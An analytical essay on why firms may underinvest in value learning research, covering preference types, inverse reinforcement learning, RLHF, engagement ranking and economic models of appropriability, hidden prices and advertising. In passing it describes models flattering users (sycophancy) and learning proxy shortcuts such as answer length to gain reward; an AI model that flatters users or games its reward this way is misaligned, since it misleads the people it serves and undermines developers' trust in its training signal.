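# Commercial Incentives and the Underinvestment in Value Learning Research

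## What value learning is, and what it would mean to underinvest in it

Value learning is research on how an AI system can infer what people want or care about, and act on it. The field exists because people's goals are hard to write down. A programmer can state the rules of chess in full, but nobody has managed the same for "be a good assistant to this person", so researchers study how a system can learn the goal from what people do, what they say, and which of two answers they prefer. Firms that sell chatbots, video feeds and online shopping do much of this work themselves, because a firm that misjudges what its customers want tends to lose them. But these firms earn their money from use and sales, which can diverge from what is good for the customer, and this is why some people suspect that they underinvest in value learning.

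*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) divides the task in two. A system has to work out what its operators intend, and its designers have to build it to pursue those intentions. Success at one does not ensure success at the other. Soares compares this to humans, who understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but use contraceptives anyway. He was writing about superintelligent machines, but the distinction also applies to ordinary products. A company's model may predict quite accurately that a customer would rather be asleep, and the product may still send her messages.

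### One user, three preferences

Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant on Sunday that she wants to be asleep by eleven. At midnight on Tuesday, she is still chatting with it about a television series and asks for one more fan theory. What does she want?

Her revealed preference, inferred from her choices, is to keep chatting. Her stated preference, what she said on Sunday, is to sleep. Her reflective preference is what she would want after thinking it over with the relevant facts, such as how she feels after a month of short nights. It may differ from her stated preference, since she might conclude that she is lonely, that two late conversations a week do her good, and that the other five nights are a mistake.

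Economists have a simple model of how the first two can differ in the same person. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, take someone who gives full weight to the present moment and half weight to everything later. Suppose she loses 4 units of fun by stopping the chat and gains 6 from a rested morning. At noon both lie in the future, so she halves both, gets −2 + 3 = +1, and plans an early night. At midnight the loss is immediate and she halves only the benefit, so she gets −4 + 3 = −1 and stays up, though her tastes have not changed. Beshears and colleagues conclude that in such a case revealed preferences are not a reliable guide to normative preferences, their term for the person's actual interests.

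The gap between what people say they want and what they do is also common outside the model. Beshears and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, while 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year but failed to quit. At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey thought their savings rate was too low. A third of those planned to raise it within two months, and almost none did. Economists have traditionally dismissed such statements as cheap talk. Beshears and colleagues would give them some weight but not treat them as decisive, since people also say things to make an impression.

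Reflective preference is the hardest of the three to observe, because nobody can log it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that anyone who wants to serve it must apply a corrective filter to observed preferences, and the choice of filter is not a purely empirical matter. Beshears and colleagues describe six partial methods, several of which would fit the assistant. The company could make every new user choose a bedtime setting, with no default; give more weight to the habits of long-time users than to those of newcomers; or look at what users choose once they know the facts about sleep. None of these is expensive for a large software company, but each requires somebody to decide that the question is worth asking.

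Even a perfect measure of reflective preference would not measure long-term welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes over months or years. A well-informed person can still choose something that is bad for them. Gabriel lists reflective preference and welfare as separate targets for an AI system, alongside instructions, intentions, revealed preferences and moral values.

### How preferences get into a system

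Three routes matter for commercial products, and they draw on different evidence.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers give a system a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse method, engineers instead record what somebody does, search for reward functions under which that behaviour would have been the best available, and give the inferred function to a machine. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem for cases where the observed behaviour is optimal. They named its central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour.

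Two people could behave like the midnight user for different reasons. One values a rested morning at 6 and gives the future half weight; the other values it at only 3 and gives the future full weight. At midnight, going to bed is worth −4 + 3 to both, so both keep chatting. A system that sees only the midnight log cannot tell them apart, yet the first would be grateful for a nudge towards bed and the second would find it a nuisance. Asking them at noon what they plan to do that night would distinguish them, since the first plans to sleep and the second does not.

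Developers of language models use a close relative of this method when they learn from demonstrations, which are sample answers of the kind they want. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, go further and review language model alignment as a whole as a case of inverse reinforcement learning. Usually, though, developers just train the model to reproduce the samples, a step known as supervised fine-tuning, which yields no explicit goal that anyone could inspect. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tried to recover one. They described each answer by eight features, including its length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, fitted a simple classifier to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers, and used the classifier's output as the reward. With 4,000 demonstrations,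 half for adults and half for children, fine-tuning alone beat the original model in 79.0% of decided comparisons, and adding the inferred reward raised that to 85.8%. Rewarding the fine-tuned model directly for high helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead gave only 73.8%, so the demonstrations evidently held information that the scores did not.

The paper's title refers to humans, but in its main experiment one language model wrote the demonstrations, another scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a third judged the winners. The result is good evidence about a technique but no evidence about what adults or children want. Research on "preferences" can have this limitation without anyone intending it.

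The second route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce outputs that people rate higher. Safety researchers first developed it, and it is now a standard part of how companies build chatbots. It works in three steps.

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. The developer repeats this many thousands of times.
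2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. It gives every answer *A* a score *r(A)*, and the usual formula turns a difference in scores into a probability: P(rater prefers *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r(A)* − *r(B)*)). Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

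Suppose answer *A* offers another fan theory, while answer *B* reminds the user of her bedtime and suggests going on tomorrow. If 75 of 100 raters pick *A*, the formula fits when *A* scores about 1.1 points more than *B*, because 1 / (1 + e^−1.1) is about 0.75. The third step then increases the majority's advantage. If the chatbot began by giving the two answers equally often, and the developer sets the weight of the penalty at 0.5, the best policy gives *A* about nine times in ten. With a weaker penalty, the share is even closer to 100%. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, a method called direct preference optimisation, but it uses the same evidence.

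A reward model learns from a particular kind of stated preference, in which a rater reads two texts and judges them within minutes. Often the rater is not the user, and nobody later asks the user how things turned out. The model can also learn a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. Soares retells the parable of a classifier that was supposed to spot tanks hidden among trees but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Wiliński and colleagues found a milder case in their own system, where answer length offered a shortcut to reward.

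The third route is to rank by predicted engagement, without asking anyone anything. Engagement means measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, messages sent and return visits. The company logs what users did with past items, trains a model to predict what a given user will do with each new candidate, combines the predictions into a score and shows the candidate with the highest score. It then checks changes to the formula with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions. If a closing question gives the midnight user an 80% chance of replying and "good night" gives her a 10% chance, a system that ranks by replies picks the question. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe this as a revealed-preference assumption built into the way platforms model their users, and compare it to a party host who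 sees an empty bowl of crisps and concludes that the guest wants more.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align a system with people's values, since preferences can be misinformed, harmful or adapted to bad circumstances. But according to Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, developers of most widely deployed systems still assume, openly or tacitly, that a system that behaves as people prefer will also act in line with their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes a middle position that seems right for present purposes: people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are usable proxies for these but poor final targets.

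### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ends of a scale for how much a system might learn about what people want. Narrow value learning aims to learn what a user wants from a particular task, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing one bug without introducing others. Ambitious value learning aims to learn what people value overall, well enough that a machine could keep pursuing their goals in situations no human has faced or thought about.

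Ambitious value learning is very difficult. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* defines it as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, such that a system maximising that function could make the world better than people would have made it themselves. Much of inverse reinforcement learning aims only to imitate people, and an imitator can at best match the person it copies. To do better, a system needs to know which of the person's actions were mistakes, and it cannot learn this from behaviour alone. People also care about much more than they can ever show in their actions, as de Font-Reaulx (2025) notes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, so a system must predict the rest from a small sample. He thinks this is possible because values are rationally connected, so a system can infer some from others. Shah is less hopeful and suspects that ambitious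 value learning is the wrong goal.

Christiano argues that narrow value learning is more useful than it looks. People have many clear intermediate goals, such as keeping control over the systems they deploy, and a machine could learn these without resolving deep questions about the good life. It could also help people deliberate with fewer errors while leaving the conclusions to them. He has the impression, though he gives no figures, that researchers interested in safety for its own sake mostly think about ambitious value learning, while practically minded researchers mostly think about the narrow kind.

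I think most readers would class the bedtime case as narrow value learning. Christiano's description of narrow value learning includes help with errors that the user would recognise as errors, and the midnight user would recognise hers by the next morning. A critic can therefore ask companies to treat her better without asking anyone to solve moral philosophy first. If a company spends nothing on ambitious value learning, that is by itself weak evidence of neglect, because people who work on the problem professionally disagree about whether the project can succeed.

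### What underinvestment means

Underinvesting in a line of research means spending less on it than its benefit to everyone would justify. The definition depends on the gap between the private return, which is what the party paying for the research gets from it, and the social return, which is what everyone gets, including that party.

A hypothetical company could spend $2 million following ten thousand users for a year to find out whether bedtime reminders leave them better off. The company would earn $1.5 million from better retention, meaning a larger share of users who come back after a week or a month. The users would gain $3 million worth of sleep and productive mornings, and rival companies that copied the feature would gain another $1 million. The study is worth doing because its total return is $5.5 million, but a company that considers only its own finances would not fund it, because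 it would lose $500,000. If the reminders work by getting people to close the app, the company may even earn less than it would without them.

On this definition, the size of a firm's research budget doesn't show whether it is underinvesting. A firm can spend heavily on studying its users and still underinvest in the one study that would have helped them most, and it can be right to spend very little on some topics. Some research may also be worth more to the company than to the world, such as research into which closing question keeps people typing.

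There is a serious case that firms underinvest in value learning only slightly, or not at all. Learning what people want makes products better, and people pay for better products, so firms should fund the research on their own. RLHF is the obvious example. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) observes that RLHF began in safety research but also made chatbots' answers more helpful, and it lists usefulness among companies' incentives to do safety work. Of the 80 safety papers it found from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, 39% were about improving human feedback, more than any other topic. Inverse reinforcement learning has also succeeded commercially, without a push from regulators or philanthropists. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how engineers inferred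 drivers' preferences from the routes they took, across a road network with hundreds of millions of states, and improved route quality by 16–24% worldwide.

The argument is convincing for route planning. A driver who takes the quicker road usually also says she wants it, and would say so on reflection, so a firm that learns her revealed preference has learned nearly everything it needs. The midnight chat is different because the three preferences diverge and the firm earns more from one than from the others. How far the opposing view holds for AI products in general is an empirical question that depends on what share of their uses resemble route planning rather than the midnight chat.

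### Four claims in one

People who say that companies underinvest in value learning may mean any of four things, and evidence for one can count against another.

People who say that value learning gets too little investment may mean that firms spend too little on it. A direct test would compare firms' research budgets, broken down by question, with the benefits to everybody, but outsiders rarely see such budgets. They have to rely on two kinds of indirect evidence. One is economic theory, which predicts which findings would let the firm that funded them keep the gains. The other is a comparison with the agendas and funding of safety-focused groups, meaning the non-profits, academic centres, public institutes and funders whose stated aim is to reduce risks from advanced AI.

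A different complaint is that firms spend plenty but study the wrong questions. They measure whether a user liked an answer, but not whether she was glad of it a month later. Three kinds of evidence bear on this complaint. Formal models show what an analyst can and cannot infer from behaviour, however much of it there is. Controlled experiments can test whether the answers people approve of also serve them well. Publication counts are relevant too, provided that someone sorts the papers by research question instead of relying on the label "human feedback".

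Firms may also do the right research without publishing it. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons: results can help competitors, publication can raise national security concerns, and writing a paper is a chore. Publication counts can help detect this only when combined with company records, which sometimes reveal unpublished studies. If much of the work is secret, a low paper count is not good evidence that firms spend too little.

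The last claim is that firms do not use what they find. The main evidence for it is company records from social media platforms and chatbot developers, which can include both an internal finding and the product decision that followed. Soares's distinction between working out what people intend and acting on it also applies to firms. A company that paid for a good study, learned that its late-night messages were making users lose sleep, and kept sending them did not underinvest in research, and a larger research budget would not have helped the users.

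## Economic theory: which research on preferences pays a firm

Whether a firm funds a study of its users depends partly on appropriability, which is how much of the gains from research its funder can keep. Richard Nelson used the idea in 1959 to explain why firms fund too little basic science, and Kenneth Arrow extended it to invention in general in 1962.

Suppose a study costs 10, earns the firm 6 and is worth 30 to everyone, the firm included. Like the year-long bedtime study described earlier, it is worth doing but would lose the firm money, because the firm keeps only 20% of the benefit. That share is low by ordinary standards. Lumen Learning's *Why the Private Sector Underinvests in Innovation*, a textbook page, reports that inventors typically receive between a third and a half of the economic benefits of their innovations. With a third, the firm would get 10 and break even, and with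 half, it would get 15 and go ahead. A critic therefore has to show that the firm's share would be too small to cover the cost. Pointing out that other people would benefit isn't enough, since other people benefit from nearly all research.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why the share is often small. A buyer cannot judge what a finding is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has it without paying. A firm that uses a finding in a product reveals at least part of it, and employees who change jobs spread the rest. Patents only partly prevent this, because it is hard to define where one idea ends and a similar one begins. Research is also risky, which deters firms unless they are large enough to spread the risk over many projects. Arrow expected underinvestment to be greatest in basic research, whose results are used only in further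 research.

Some value learning resembles basic research in this respect. A reliable method for finding out what people would want on reflection would help every company that builds an assistant, and the company that developed it would struggle to charge the others for using it.

Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, corrected two assumptions in his earlier argument. He had assumed that nobody could patent the results of basic science, but companies have since patented isolated genes and purified proteins. He had also assumed that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses. His study of the transistor changed his mind, and he now counts computer science among the fields where people seek deep understanding in order to solve practical problems. Both corrections make it more likely that firms will fund some fundamental research,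 as they have with RLHF.

The theory is also compatible with high total spending on research. *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts annual spending on research and development at $463 billion private and $138 billion public, but argues that the total is still well below the social optimum.

### Findings that spread and data that stay

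Arrow noticed that an entrepreneur learns about demand in his field simply by doing business, while outsiders can learn the same things only with special effort. The engagement logs of a feed or a chatbot fit this description well. The company records each click and message at little extra cost, and its rivals cannot see them.

Suppose a company can fund either of two research projects, each with a budget of 10. The first trains a model on the company's own logs to predict which item a user will open next. It creates 16 in total value, of which the company keeps 15. The second establishes that people who set themselves a bedtime are usually grateful for a reminder. It creates 30, but the company keeps only 6 because the finding fits in one sentence and a rival can learn it by downloading the app. A manager who only wants to cover costs will choose the first project. This pushes research towards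 revealed preference even if nobody at the company wants to exploit anyone.

The company could also keep the raw data from a year-long study of users' sleep, so research on welfare does not always become available to rivals. If the benefit comes from knowing which users would welcome a reminder, rivals can copy the button but not the knowledge of when to show it. Appropriability thus gives firms more reason to build private models of each user's long-term interests than to establish general facts about people. Arrow also saw a drawback to this secrecy, since no one else can use a finding that a firm keeps to itself.

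Arrow also showed that a monopolist has less incentive to innovate than an inventor who can license an invention to a competitive industry, because the monopolist gains only the increase over the profit it already earns. If a dominant company earns a profit of 8 from its present product and would earn 10 from a much better one, the improvement is worth 2 to it, while an outside inventor who could collect the whole profit would gain 10. Arrow's proof concerns inventions that cut costs. If the result also applies to feeds, a company with a very profitable feed has a weak incentive to find out whether a different one would serve people better.

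### When hidden prices pay better than value

Appropriability can explain why a firm neglects research that would help its users, but not why it would pay for research that harms them, especially if rivals can copy the result. *Exploitative Innovation* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2016) offers an explanation by comparing innovations that make a product more valuable to customers with "exploitative" innovations, which raise the hidden price a firm can collect from customers.

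In their model, at least three firms sell the same product. Each firm sets a transparent price, which customers see when they choose, and a hidden price, such as an overdraft fee, which they pay later. The customers are naive, meaning they ignore hidden prices when they choose. Any firm can educate them at no cost, and if one does, all customers learn about all hidden prices. Before the firms set prices, one of them can pay for an innovation, which the others may be able to copy.

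If transparent prices can fall freely, competition returns the hidden fees to customers. Each firm knows that a new customer will pay fees later, so it cuts its transparent price to attract her. In the paper's example, a product costs $100 to supply and the hidden price is $50, so the transparent price falls to $50. If one firm then finds a way to charge a hidden price of $70, and its rivals can copy enough of the method to charge $60, the innovator earns $10 per customer, the part its rivals couldn't copy. It would earn the same $10 from a product improvement worth $20 to customers if its rivals could copy only $10 of that value. Firms therefore have no more reason to invest in exploiting customers than in improving the product, and no firm will spend money on an innovation that its rivals can copy in full.

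This changes when the transparent price cannot fall far enough. A bank that paid people to open accounts would attract some who took the money and avoided the fees, so firms tend to stop at a price of about zero. If a firm can still make a profit at the lowest possible transparent price, competition no longer returns all of the hidden fees to customers.

Take four firms with a quarter of the customers each. The product costs 10 to supply and is worth 18 to each customer. The transparent price is at its floor of 0, and the hidden price is 50. Each firm makes 40 on each of its own customers, or 10 when averaged over all customers in the market. A firm that exposed the fees could win the whole market, but it could charge at most 18 and would make 8. It does better by keeping quiet. In general, firms keep quiet if

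*s*(*f* + *a* − *c*) ≥ *v* − *c*

where *s* is the market share of each firm, *f* the price floor, *a* the hidden price, *c* the cost and *v* the value to the customer. The table shows what one firm would gain from four innovations, with profits averaged over all customers.

| Innovation | Can rivals copy it? | Innovator's profit | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden price rises from 50 to 58 | Yes, fully | 10 → 12 | 2 |
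| Value rises from 18 to 19 | Yes, fully | 10 → 10 | 0 |
| Value rises from 18 to 26 | Yes, fully | 10 → 0 | It would pay to prevent it |
| Value rises from 18 to 30 | No | 10 → 12 | 2 |

The higher hidden price benefits all four firms, and the innovator gets a quarter of the extra 8. The small improvement in value earns nothing, because customers already buy the product and every rival offers the same improvement. The larger copyable improvement wipes out the firms' profits. Exposing the fees would now bring in 26 − 10 = 16, so someone does it, and competition drives the total price down to cost. If rivals cannot copy the improvement, the fees are still exposed, but the innovator can charge 12 more than the others and comes out slightly ahead.

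An exploitative innovation can also make deception possible. With a hidden price of 40, each firm would make only 7.5 by keeping quiet but could make 8 by exposing the fees, so customers learn the truth and profits are zero. If one firm discovers how to charge 48 and its rivals copy it, each can make 9.5 by keeping quiet, and the deception lasts. The innovator would therefore benefit from teaching its rivals the method.

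Some of these results depend on simplifying assumptions. The basic model has a fixed number of customers, so a better product cannot bring in new ones. When Heidhues and colleagues relax this assumption, they find that small improvements in value earn something, but still less than exploitative innovations of the same size, as long as the price floor is below what a monopolist would charge. They also acknowledge that it is unrealistic for one firm to educate everybody for free. If firms cannot educate customers, copyable improvements earn nothing instead of causing the loss shown in the third row of the table.

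Since every firm has less than the whole market, the formula's condition can hold only if customers pay more in total than the product is worth to them. When rivals can easily expose hidden prices, the model therefore applies to purchases that people would regret outright, and has little bearing on good products with an irritating feature.

The paper's examples come mainly from finance, where firms quickly copied each other's teaser rates and complicated fees. It contrasts credit cards with hotels, which could invent many more surprise charges but mostly haven't, and acknowledges other plausible explanations. This evidence fits the paper's model, but the paper does not test the model against alternatives.

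They do not discuss feeds or chatbots, so applying their argument to either is an inference. A free feed that makes money already charges the lowest transparent price. If lost sleep or bad purchases count as the hidden price, research on how to keep people scrolling could be profitable even when every rival copies it. The analogy is imperfect because a bank receives every dollar of an overdraft fee, whereas a platform earns only a little from an hour of a user's lost sleep, and users can see the time passing. A chatbot that loses money on its free users does not meet the paper's condition, and a company with a paid plan can still compete by cutting the price. The argument therefore applies best to profitable free feeds and rather poorly to subscription assistants.

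### Advertising against subscription

In the model in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025), the harm comes from advertising. A platform shows people entertainment mixed with advertisements for a product. The advertisements are informative because they look more appealing to people the product would suit. But they sometimes appeal to people it wouldn't suit, and naive users underestimate how often this happens.

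The paper illustrates this with an example of 100 users. The product suits 50 of them, and the advertisement appeals to 35 of those 50 and to 15 of the others. A sophisticated user who likes the advertisement concludes that the product has a 70% chance of suiting her, since it suits 35 of the 50 users who like the advertisement. If she doesn't like it, she puts the chance at 30%. The average estimate among sophisticated users stays at 50%, as it was before the campaign. Naive users believe that the advertisement never appeals to people the product doesn't suit. Those who like it are certain that the product will suit them, those who don't put the chance at about 23%, and the average rises to about 62%.

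In the model, people buy in proportion to these estimates. Advertising to sophisticated users moves purchases towards the people who will enjoy the product, but total sales stay the same, so the seller will not pay for it. Advertising to naive users raises total sales, so the seller pays the platform for it. The seller also raises its price, which hurts sophisticated buyers even if they never use the platform.

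Acemoglu and colleagues find that both sophisticated and naive users are worse off under advertising than under a subscription. A platform without competitors charges subscribers the full value of the entertainment, so they are as well off as they would be without the platform, while advertising leaves users worse off than that. Offering a choice of plans does not help, because sophisticated users subscribe while naive users take the free plan with many advertisements, and product prices still rise. They also find that neither competition between platforms nor letting naive users learn from disappointing purchases removes the problem, although learning reduces it.

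They also consider a platform that can choose how misleading its advertisements are, and show that it makes naive users as mistaken as possible. If this applies to research budgets, such a platform would pay to learn who overrates advertisements and would earn nothing by teaching people to judge them better. The model doesn't include research, so this is an inference. The results also hold only if naive users are too optimistic, and the paper says that its framework suits search poorly, because people who search care mainly about the answer to their query. Much chatbot use resembles search in this way.

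A field experiment on Facebook led to a much more favourable view of advertising. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 American users install a browser extension. After six weeks of observation, the extension hid most advertisements from one group and replaced many targeted advertisements for another group with ones Facebook had chosen for other people. Each group had its own control group.

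Hiding advertisements reduced the share that users saw by 82%, but their time on Facebook rose by only 6%, or about 40 seconds a day. This increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis, although it was in analyses that limited the influence of extreme users. The amount people wanted to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks did not change significantly. Most users do not seem greatly bothered by the advertisements.

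Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues then used these estimates to simulate other business models. Advertising and subscription gave similar profits, but advertising gave users a higher consumer surplus (the value they get from the product minus what they pay for it). People put up with advertisements but leave when a platform charges them. When the simulated users could choose, about 17% paid for the version without advertisements.

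This is a good reply to anyone who thinks subscriptions are automatically better for users. It does not refute Acemoglu and colleagues, because the two papers measure different costs. The experiment did not track what people bought or whether they regretted it, and it could not detect higher product prices. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a nine-year experiment in which advertisements caused Facebook users little annoyance, and suggest that the main social costs lie elsewhere. The result on consumer surplus comes from the simulations, which hold content quality constant, whereas many critics worry that advertising leads platforms to choose worse content. The simulations also rely on users' own valuations, so they count someone who overrates Facebook as well served.

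Replacing targeted advertisements had no statistically significant effect on time spent during the first six weeks, but reduced it by 13% over nineteen weeks. A company that stopped the test after six weeks would have concluded that badly matched advertisements did not reduce engagement. In this case, a longer study would have been profitable for the firm, regardless of any public benefit.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

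Even when research on long-term welfare would be profitable, a company has to get its employees to do it. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's multitask model (1991) explains why this can be difficult. In the model, an employee divides her effort between two tasks, and her employer can measure the results of only one. If the employer pays more for measured results, she works harder on that task and neglects the other. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have less reason to spend time encouraging curiosity or creative thinking.

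Suppose a product team has ten weeks to divide between increasing this month's clicks and finding out whether users are glad of the product a year later. The company needs both, because the value of the work equals the weeks spent on one task multiplied by the weeks spent on the other. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. On a flat salary, the team has no preference between the tasks and follows its instructions. With a bonus for clicks, it spends all ten weeks on them, and the value falls to 10 × 0 = 0. A larger bonus would not help. Holmström and Milgrom show that in this case the employer does best to pay a flat salary, even though it could measure one of the tasks well.

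The argument depends on the two tasks competing for the same time. If understanding users in depth also produced more clicks, a bonus for clicks would encourage both. The employer can avoid this competition by giving the tasks to different people, which Holmström and Milgrom recommend when some work is much harder to measure than the rest. A company that evaluates everyone by short A/B tests should therefore neglect long-term welfare more than a company with a separate research team on fixed pay.

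Training a model on human ratings creates a similar problem, although a model is not a paid employee. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that raters who lack expertise judge answers by their fluency, confidence and length, so training rewards answers that look competent. They want developers to evaluate outcomes instead, such as whether a business plan produces a business or whether medical advice improves health. They also call for research on what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences.

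An obvious objection is that no company could afford to train its assistant for good outcomes for users. People may choose the assistant that pleases them in the moment over the one that serves them better, much as they have with media that compete for their attention. If so, a company that trains for outcomes will lose customers to one that trains for approval, and research on better targets will have no commercial use.

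Kazeev and Phan reply that a procedure can win raters' approval without producing the most marketable model. The companies that use RLHF also treat sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this is untruthful or against their interests, as a defect to fix. Kazeev and Phan add that present market conditions may not last, since the harm from approval-seeking AI could create pressure for change.

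The first reply is more convincing. What a rater clicks on does differ from what a customer will keep paying for, so some research on better targets could be profitable. But the reply does not show that removing all sycophancy would be profitable, and a company might stop once customers no longer notice it. Harm might eventually change the market, but Kazeev and Phan offer no estimate for this possibility. They also concede part of the objection. They write that an assistant that scolds people for requesting a sales pitch will lose out to one that doesn't, so they would let an assistant write the pitch but not invent a testimonial.

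### When long-term welfare is profitable

The study at the beginning of this section cost 10 and earned 6. The firm would fund it if something raised the firm's own return by more than 4. Retention, paying customers, reputation and liability could all do this, but only under certain conditions.

A company can profit from helping its users if people leave products that are bad for them. Suppose a user brings in 10 a month and 90% of users stay from one month to the next. The company can expect 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 from her in total. A bedtime reminder reduces monthly revenue to 9. If it raises the proportion who stay to 92%, the total becomes 9 / 0.08 = 112.5 and the reminder pays for itself. If the proportion rises only to 90.5%, the total is about 95 and the company loses money. The break-even point is 91%, just one percentage point above the original rate, and a company needs a large, long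 study to detect a difference that small. Finding out whether such gains occur in practice would require the platforms' own records. The argument also fails if people stay out of habit, because retention figures don't distinguish a satisfied customer from someone who regrets her late nights but keeps coming back.

Paying customers help if they bear the consequences of a bad product and can recognise them. An employer who buys an assistant for 500 engineers will notice if the code keeps breaking and may cancel the contract, so research on what works after six months is worth money to the seller. A flat subscription also removes one reason to prolong a conversation, because each extra message raises the company's computing costs but not its revenue. But payment alone is not enough. Credit card customers pay their banks a great deal, and they are the main example in the model of exploitative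 innovation. A subscriber who decides each month whether to renew may also judge the assistant by how pleasant it was.

Delaney and colleagues list reputation, along with regulation and usefulness, among AI companies' incentives for safety work. Reputation works as an incentive only when outsiders can see the harm and trace it to a particular company. An assistant that invents a legal case can embarrass its maker within a day, but one that makes a million people lose twenty minutes of sleep probably won't, because each of them has other explanations for being tired. Independent measurement would strengthen this incentive. If a trusted organisation published annual comparisons of how users fared, a company could gain customers by improving its score, and research on how to improve it would become profitable.

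Liability makes a company pay for harm that its users would otherwise bear. If there is a 10% chance that a court will order it to pay 60, the expected cost is 6. A study that shows how to avoid the harm is then worth 6 more to the company. If the study costs 10 and was already worth 6, its value rises to 12 and the company will fund it. However, the study may also become evidence. If a written finding of harm would raise the expected damages by 3 in cases where the company fails to fix the problem quickly, the study's value falls to 9 and the company will not fund it. Liability therefore encourages research most when the law also penalises companies for failing to investigate. It does little for research into benefits that users never received, since people seldom sue over a product that could have been better for them.

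Where none of these forces is strong enough, Arrow's remedy is for governments or other bodies that do not depend on profit to pay for the research. He observed that universities, governments and private individuals already funded most basic research in his day. By the same logic, safety-focused groups would do the most good by funding research on long-term welfare whose general findings any company could use, and the least by repeating work on immediate approval that companies already have reason to fund.

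### What the theory predicts

The models imply some predictions that outsiders can check. One is that companies spend more on predicting behaviour from their own logs than on general research into what people want on reflection. Another is that companies with profitable free feeds are more willing than subscription companies to develop engagement tricks that rivals can copy. A third is that long-term studies are more common where customers renew large contracts on the basis of results. If subscription and advertising companies studied much the same things, the business model would matter less than Acemoglu and colleagues suggest. If a company kept funding general research on users' welfare and gave the findings away, appropriability could not explain its behaviour, although a concern for its reputation might.

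Nobody can derive from theory how large these effects are, what share of the benefits an AI company keeps, or how many of its users misjudge the product. Nelson has also come to doubt that market failure alone explains enough. He thinks one also has to look at how universities and scientific communities work. A company's research may likewise depend on who works there and what they care about.

It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a piece of research is exploitative. Heidhues and colleagues say that reliably distinguishing exploitative from value-increasing innovations seems extremely difficult, even in finance, where the hidden price is a sum of money. It is harder still with research on preferences. The same study of what keeps lonely people talking to a chatbot could help a company comfort them or keep them up until two in the morning.

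## Formal models: what behaviour reveals about what people value

A firm that would profit from serving its users well still has to find out what serves them, and a log of every click may not be enough. Two people with different tastes can leave identical logs, as the two midnight users did earlier. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* reports a stronger result by Mindermann and Armstrong. An observer who knew how a person would respond to every possible situation still could not determine what she wants, unless he already knew how rational she is. Choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour does not solve the problem. Whichever explanation he picks, he cannot rule out that acting on it would harm her at least half as much as the worst possible policy.

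The proof applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people make mistakes. A company that wants to learn more than its logs contain therefore has to add an assumption. This is true even if it runs surveys, because answering a question is also behaviour, and the answer helps only if the company assumes that it is related to what the person wants.

### An impulsive side and a reflective side

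Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy but which can observe only their engagement. A user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Her reflective side gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it wants more. Each item also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. After each item, there is a probability *p* that her impulsive side moves straight on to the next one, whatever her reflective side would choose. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content and *q* its span.

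A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective side is still interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. In the second, it has had enough, but the impulsive side continues for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items. These cost her time and give her nothing. Adding the two phases gives

items watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The platform can measure the first quantity but not the second. If it changes its content and sessions get longer, *q* may have risen, which is good for the user as long as the items are worth her time, or *p* may have risen, which is bad for her. The platform cannot distinguish the two with an A/B test of session length. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider who built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed would face the same problem, so removing the profit motive would not solve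 it.

### Two feeds

Suppose the time a user gives each item is worth 1 to her. On feed A, she views 10 items worth 1.2 each on average, so she receives 12 and gives up 10, a net gain of 2. On feed B, she views 30 items worth 0.8 each on average, so she receives 24 and gives up 30, a net loss of 6. A company that chooses the feed with longer sessions will choose B.

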